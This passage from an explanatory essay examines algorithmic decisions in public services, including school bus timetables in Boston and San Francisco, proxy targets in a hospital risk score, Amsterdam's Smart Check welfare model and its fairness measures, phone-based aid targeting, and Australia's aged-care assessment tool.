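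Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, proposed a simpler protection, which was to limit changes in any school's start time to one hour a year. A high school could still move from 7:30 to 8:30, but an elementary school that started at 9:30 could not start before 8:30 the next year. Schools that already started by 8:30 would have to take the 7:30 slots, or the city would have to pay for more buses. A school could also still move from 9:30 to 7:15 over three years, because the limit applies only to each year's change.

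### A vocal, better-off minority

Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab gives evidence in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* for a different explanation, that the objective was sound and privileged families blocked the plan. Ito had signed a newspaper article criticising the changes. The MIT researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. He came to think that the plan was much better for most people, and that the families who benefited had probably paid less attention.

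The old timetable favoured wealthier areas, so some families did have an advantage to defend. But a photograph of one protest cannot show which families would have lost out under the plan, because parents who work evenings or cannot pay a babysitter are less likely to attend. The civil rights groups opposed the plan on behalf of poorer families. The later meetings, several in less wealthy neighbourhoods, regularly drew about 100 people each.

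It is also unclear whether most families would have gained. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, was confident that the timetable would be "an improvement for the majority of families", according to Sleep Review. Officials could have tested this by counting the parents in their survey who rated their school's new time above its current one. The average preference score does not show how many did. Later starts also had drawbacks for some of the teenagers they were meant to help. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* supported later high school starts but reported students' concerns about jobs, after-school activities and looking after younger siblings.

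Even a majority in favour would not have been enough to decide the question, because losing a job or more than half the family's income harms a parent much more than an extra hour's sleep helps a teenager.

### Asking about times instead of timetables

Critics also blamed the consultation. The survey asked respondents "How do you feel about the following start times" for themselves or their student. It didn't mention buses, costs or the effect on other schools, so a parent could favour later high school starts without knowing which elementary schools would have to start earlier. WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) reports that parents mostly accepted the later high school starts but objected to the 7:15 starts for young children that the district said were necessary to allow them.

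Citizens for Public Schools (2018), an advocacy group, complained that the district had never shown parents the actual changes during 18 months of consultation. Unlike participants at the Pittsburgh food charity, Boston's parents could not test and correct the priorities. The contest had asked the researchers only for a technical solution, not for a tool the public could use. After the plan collapsed, the *Boston Globe* published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the effects.

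Ratings of start times also leave out how much a family's schedule would have to change. Two parents might both give 7:15 the lowest rating, but one has a child who already starts at 7:30, while the other has arranged work and childcare around a 9:30 start. The second parent learns how much they have to rearrange only when the new timetable arrives.

Better consultation would probably have revealed these problems earlier, but it might not have produced agreement. Ito believes that people who understood the goals would have accepted the plan as better overall, but nobody has tested this. The civil rights groups knew about the district's equity analysis and still rejected its definition of equity. Officials knew from the survey that early starts were unpopular, but they needed to learn how much harm those starts would do and to whom, and then to change the objective. Bertsimas and colleagues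 accept part of this criticism, since they call the families' concerns legitimate and say the program could include them as new objectives.

### San Francisco's near-optimal timetables

San Francisco's chief of operations contacted Delarue in December 2020. According to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, the city's schools started at as many as 18 different times, and a new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00. Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin describe their method in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

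They first simplified the estimate of bus costs so that the program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, instead of the half hour or so it took in Boston. They then generated a few thousand timetables with bus costs close to the lowest possible. Officials compared these in a shared spreadsheet and ticked boxes to impose conditions. If they objected to something in a timetable, they could add a condition to rule it out, look at the timetables that met the condition, and repeat.

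When the objective leaves out something that matters, it makes sense to search for solutions close to the optimum. Suppose the cheapest timetable needs 200 buses and moves some schools by two hours, while another needs 202 buses and moves no school by more than 40 minutes. The second is worse if cost is the only goal, but if disruption also counts, neither is better on both goals and both can lie on the Pareto frontier. A program that returns only the cheapest timetable would not show officials the second one. *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), from INFORMS, a professional association for operations researchers, reports that San Francisco's tool showed officials how much each choice would disrupt existing routines and how it would affect bus costs.

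Lian's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a "chicken-and-egg dilemma" in which officials know the goals but cannot solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the goals. If the two have to consult each other after every attempt, they spend most of their time waiting. Suppose officials need 40 attempts and each exchange with the researchers takes two days. The process takes 80 days, and a program that runs in seconds instead of half an hour saves only about 20 hours of computing. If officials can run the program themselves, they avoid most of the 80 days. Similarly, in a mathematical model by Delarue and his colleagues, reducing the teams' dependence on each other helped more than making either team faster.

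Turning objections into constraints also gives power to whoever can add them. If one school's objection becomes a constraint and another's doesn't, the second school is more likely to get the start time nobody wants. Officials can reduce this risk by checking how much each constraint worsens the overall schedule and which schools have no constraints protecting them.

By April 2021 the district had assigned each school a start time of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would also finish at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 elementary school parents and staff, a majority approved of the changes. This is better evidence than Boston's survey of preferences, because people were judging a timetable they had lived with. But it doesn't show how badly the changes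 affected those who didn't approve, and it may not include families who had already left because of the new times.

### Letting a chatbot find the missing goals

Parents and head teachers can say what bothers them about a timetable, but most cannot write constraints for an optimiser. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested whether a language model could turn such remarks into constraints and objectives. They used a simplified San Francisco problem with ten schools and three possible start times, which allows 59,049 (3¹⁰) timetables. Other language models played parents, head teachers and officials. Each had a hidden utility function but spoke in ordinary language, saying, for example, that families at one school did not want to start earlier.

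Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the system found the timetable with the highest utility for its user 65% of the time. With only one exchange, it succeeded 17% of the time, even though the simulated user tried to give it all the relevant information at the start. The user's reactions to proposals therefore helped the system discover goals that the opening request did not convey. Real people may also change their minds when they see a proposal. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, describes a method for drawing San Francisco's school zones that lets people update their preferences as they see possible zones, then uses standard voting methods to combine those preferences.

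In Drossman and colleagues' test, each conversation served one simulated person. A parent could get the ideal timetable for their own family by moving another school to the 7:50 slot, and this would count as a success. A district that gave every family such a chatbot would learn much more about what each wanted, but it would still need a welfare function, a vote or some other rule to choose between conflicting preferences.

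### Different starting points

Drossman and colleagues say that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and that San Francisco succeeded with interactive tools. Martin worked on both projects, so this account is informed but not independent. The two cities also differed in ways that could explain the result without the tools. San Francisco had a legal deadline, which made it harder for opponents to defend the old times. Its schools were teaching online when officials designed the timetable, so families would have to rebuild their routines anyway. Its earliest slot was 7:50, so no school could move from 9:30 to 7:15. The researchers had also learned from Boston's mistakes.

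The evidence about public opinion also comes from different stages. Boston's parents protested nine months before the new timetable was due to start. San Francisco's parents gave their views roughly a year after the change, when many had found new childcare or adjusted their working hours. Some of Boston's opponents might have approved of their timetable after a year, and San Francisco's parents might have organised a petition if their schools had been open when the new times were announced.

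## Screening for benefits, care and health programmes

When a computer program passes people over for extra medical care or selects them for a benefits investigation, they usually can't see how it ranked them, whereas parents in Boston could look up their school's new start time and object to it. Most of the evidence about these screening systems therefore comes from researchers, journalists and public watchdogs who obtained the records.

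### Predicting cost in place of need

In 2019 the physician Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a risk score that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as closer attention from specially trained staff. The care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted the cost of each patient's treatment. Cost looks like a reasonable proxy for need because sick people need more treatment.

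Cost understated how sick Black patients were. Their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Checking the score's accuracy would not have revealed this, because it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The system automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would rise to 46.5% if equally sick patients had equal priority.

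The researchers then trained new scores on the same data, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The original score's manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. A score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

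The number of illnesses is still a proxy. It counts mild and severe cases alike, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are more common in people with poor access to care. It also measures need rather than benefit, and the extra care might help a moderately ill patient more than the sickest one. The NHS had to consider this distinction when it chose a rule for allocating donor livers. If the number of places is fixed, each patient the new target adds displaces someone with higher expected costs and fewer illnesses.

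### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. Investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

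In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the caseworker's first decision. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of investigations that found a problem, and no bias against vulnerable groups. They projected that the program would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

Data scientists trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a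 flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The program predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which in the training data meant that city staff had judged it so. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, notes that the city admitted these judgements were subjective. If staff had been too ready to find fault with migrants' applications, the program would have learned to do the same. As with the health score, comparing the program's predictions with the staff's judgements would not reveal errors in the judgements themselves.

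### Four ways to count the wrong flags

The city gave the journalists results for the first version of the model, broken down by group. The table shows those for nationality.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
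| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests bias against Dutch applicants, while the other three suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the measure in the third row as its definition of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. By that measure, the model also placed almost twice the burden on people with a non-Western nationality as on people with a Western one, and 14% more on men than on women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch people and women.

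The choice of row matters because the groups differed in how often staff thought an investigation was justified. The published rates imply that staff thought so for about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the third row to match the Dutch figure of 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one, because the wrong flags would have fallen on a smaller share of the group.

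### Why the measures cannot all be equal

No design could have made every row of the table equal. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different true rates and a program's flags are equally reliable for both, the program cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for the two groups. The invented example below uses true rates close to Amsterdam's.

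| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Worth investigating | 48 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 24 | 30 |
| Wrongly flagged | 12 | 15 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 67% |
| Problem applications missed | 50% | 50% |
| Sound applications wrongly flagged | 23% | 38% |

The program treats the groups alike in two respects, so arithmetic makes them differ in the third. Group 2 has more correct flags, so it must also have more wrong ones for its flags to be equally reliable, and those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of sound applications. If the designers reduced group 2's wrong flags from 15 to 9, the shares of sound applications wrongly flagged (bottom row) would be roughly equal. But a flag would then be right 77% of the time in group 2 and 67% in group 1, so investigators would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the group.

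The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues mentioned earlier, from 2016, is a similar result for scores that run from 0 to 1. Call a score calibrated if, among people in either group who score 0.6, 60% really are worth investigating, and likewise for every other score. The average score in each group then equals its true rate, p. Let a be the average score of people worth investigating and b the average score of everyone else. In each group,

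p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, which rearranges to b = p × (1 − a + b)

If a and b are the same in both groups, this equation allows only one value of p unless both sides are zero. Groups with different true rates can therefore both satisfy it only if b is 0 and a is 1, which means the score makes no mistakes.

The theorems rule out complete equality on every measure, but a program that predicted better could narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore claims more than the theorems show when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The theorems also take the true rates as given. If part of the gap between 47% and 60% came from biased judgements by staff, measuring the target better would reduce the conflict between definitions.

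### Giving past cases new weights

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the past applications in its training data. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved one.

Suppose group 1 in the example is Western and group 2 is non-Western. Across both groups, 54% of applications are worth investigating. The usual reweighting formula multiplies each kind of case by the factor that brings its group's share to 54%.

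| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 48 | 1.13 | 54 |
| Western, sound | 52 | 0.88 | 46 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.90 | 54 |
| Non-Western, sound | 40 | 1.15 | 46 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an application needs investigating. An input that had predicted problems mainly because it was more common among migrants would lose its influence on the score. The weights also make missing a Western applicant's faulty application count 1.25 times as much in training as missing a non-Western applicant's.

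In tests on the city's data, reweighting almost eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the reliability of flags grew substantially. The first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that difference too. The city had not checked how its model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

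### What happened in the pilot

In a pilot in mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, but in the pilot it was about as good as they were at finding applications that deserved an investigation. Its main purpose was to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more.

Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

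Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half the training cases had deserved an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose the shares who deserved an investigation were 50% in the training data and 7% in normal use, and the two populations differed in no other way. Someone with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation, so the model would send many people to investigators on very weak evidence. Raising the threshold could fix this, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

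Chance may explain part of the gap between women and men. In a hypothetical example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. The real pilot was small enough for chance to matter in this way. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model didn't discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

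The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the first screening, although the city's own analysis had found that they too were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objected that going back also meant choosing a biased process. De Zwart thought that the city had chosen the wrong goal, and asked why it didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Smart Check's objective did not include these people's losses, and predicting errors more accurately would not have changed that.

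### Equality that helps nobody

Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of others. Investigating four more blameless Dutch applicants in every hundred, chosen at random, would have closed the gap and met the city's definition of fairness without any reweighting, but it would have helped no one.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many standard fairness methods equalise a rate across groups by worsening results for the better-served group, which is often easier than improving them for the other. This is Parfit's levelling-down objection applied to classifiers. A year earlier, Russell, Dominik Zietlow and other colleagues had studied the effect in programs that recognise features in images. They found that existing fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making the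 programs less accurate for every group, especially those the programs had served best.

A screening program might find 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first rate to 70% would make the two equal, but the program would then miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group and find no more in the second. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate, or floor, for each group instead. A floor of 80% would require the program to find more cancers in the second group but would require no change in the first. Until its predictions improve, the program can meet the floor only by sending more healthy people for further tests, so somebody still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

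Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed one of the best-known equal-error rules in 2016, had already given a reason to accept some loss of accuracy. If an institution predicts badly for one group, an equality rule makes the institution bear part of the resulting loss, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group. This argument is stronger for a bank, which loses profit when its predictions get worse, than for a cancer service, whose patients bear the loss. Another reply is that when places are limited, giving one group fewer of them leaves more for the other, so somebody does gain. Neither reply justifies investigating extra people at random. But if a welfare office treats members of one nationality as suspects by investigating them more than others, an egalitarian might still see some value in sharing the burden.

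### Finding the poor through their phones

A screening system harms the people it wrongly flags, but when it distributes aid, its worst errors fall on the people it misses, some of whom may not be in the data at all. Governments without reliable income records often use a proxy means test, such as PROGRESA's, which scores poverty from household characteristics. Some have tried mobile phone records as a cheaper alternative.

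During the pandemic, Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, used satellite images to find poor districts and phone records to find poor people. An article on Devpolicy, a blog about development policy, reports that this approach identified 47% of the poor in rural areas, compared with 33% for choosing people by location alone. But applicants needed access to a phone and a valid SIM card. About 15% of people lived in households without a phone, and a better model would not have reached them.

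An invented example shows how the average can conceal this. Of 100 poor people, 15 have no phone. A rule based on location identifies a third of each group: 28 people with phones and 5 without. A phone-based rule identifies 40 of the 85 people with phones (47%) and none of the 15 without. The total rises from 33 to 40, but the chance of help for people without phones falls from one in three to zero. If poorer people are less likely to have a phone, the phone-based rule most often excludes those in greatest need. A government could reserve part of the budget for people who apply in person, but if in-person screening cost more, it would find fewer poor people for the same money.

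Phone records do not always identify more of the poorest households than other methods. In Bangladesh, Emily Aiken and four co-authors found in 2025 that phone data identified 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test using machine learning identified 52%, according to Devpolicy. The phone method was cheaper, so it could still be better value when a government has to screen a very large population.

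Households may also change their behaviour to stay eligible. After Indonesia introduced a cash transfer programme that ranked households partly by employment status and occupation, recipients' formal employment fell by about 8% in the first year, mainly because fewer people moved into formal jobs. The effect was short-lived. According to Devpolicy, people may have feared that a formal job would make their income more visible and lose them future help. If a model weighed hundreds of signals, people couldn't tell which behaviour to avoid, which might reduce this effect or make them more cautious.

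### When the assessor cannot change the result

An assessor who meets an applicant may notice something missing from the data. In Britain, doctors can decline a liver offered to their patient under the formula. Australian aged-care assessors have no legal power to override the result of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much government-funded help an older person gets at home.

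In Australian aged care, an assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth between A$10,731 and A$78,106 a year, and another sets the person's priority for receiving the funding. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, placing someone one level too low or too high changes their funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The same article reports that, as far as public evidence shows, the designers did not test the tool against the care people later received and how well it worked. They relied on experts' estimates of the support each set of answers called for. Against expert advice, the government removed assessors' power to override the result, because it wanted consistent decisions across thousands of people.

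The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings. Public information did not explain how the system turned answers into results. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that had miscalculated people's welfare debts. These were to publish the rules and offer a clear way to seek a review, and to set up a body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report, but the ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

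Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite substantial needs. Assessors can help write a support plan, but only within the tool's limits, so they may be tempted to adjust the answers they enter until the result looks right. That would corrupt the records the department needs to improve the formula. Letting assessors openly override the result would avoid this, and a record of overrides would show for which kinds of patient the formula gives the wrong results.

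The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently. It cited 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments that informed later changes. The ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his concern that many results were inappropriate, but the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong. It is not yet known whether assessors would make fewer mistakes than the algorithms.

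That depends partly on the assessors, and the department had not checked that all of them had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Overrides would also cost money if assessors mostly used them to raise people's funding. The average step between levels is about A$9,600 a year, so raising 1,000 people by one level would cost as much as about 900 places at the lowest level. Families who argue well might get most of the increases. The department could limit this by requiring written reasons and comparing overrides across regions and language groups.

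The ombudsman recommended changing the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports that a Senate committee made a similar recommendation a month later. The government has so far offered a narrower route, in which complex cases can go to the department for review from January 2027. This would do little for people too ill to wait for a second decision. The government has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms.

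### Recipients and everyone else

A government might respond to such disputes by asking the public whether it accepts automated decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys by Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between having a benefit claim decided by officials, who would take longer (for example, eight weeks), and by an AI system, which would be faster but have a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim.

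Many people accepted somewhat more errors in return for speed, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than non-recipients. Recipients made up about 20% of the American sample, which was representative of the population, so the overall result mostly reflected the views of non-recipients. If 70% of non-recipients approved of a system and every recipient opposed it, overall approval in that sample would be 56%. The British survey recruited equal numbers of recipients and non-recipients, so the same opinions would produce 35% approval.

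Officials can't reliably guess what recipients want. When the researchers asked recipients and non-recipients to predict each other's answers, non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when accurate predictions earned a bonus. Recipients' predictions were more accurate. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

Recipients have more reason than other people to think about what a wrongful rejection would do to them, but their reluctance does not prove that an automated system would serve them worse. Some might be better off with a quick decision than an eight-week wait, and a few may distrust AI because of scandals involving much cruder systems.

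Dong and colleagues recommend involving vulnerable groups in designing such systems. Amsterdam did so through its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to leave out age. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the pilot.
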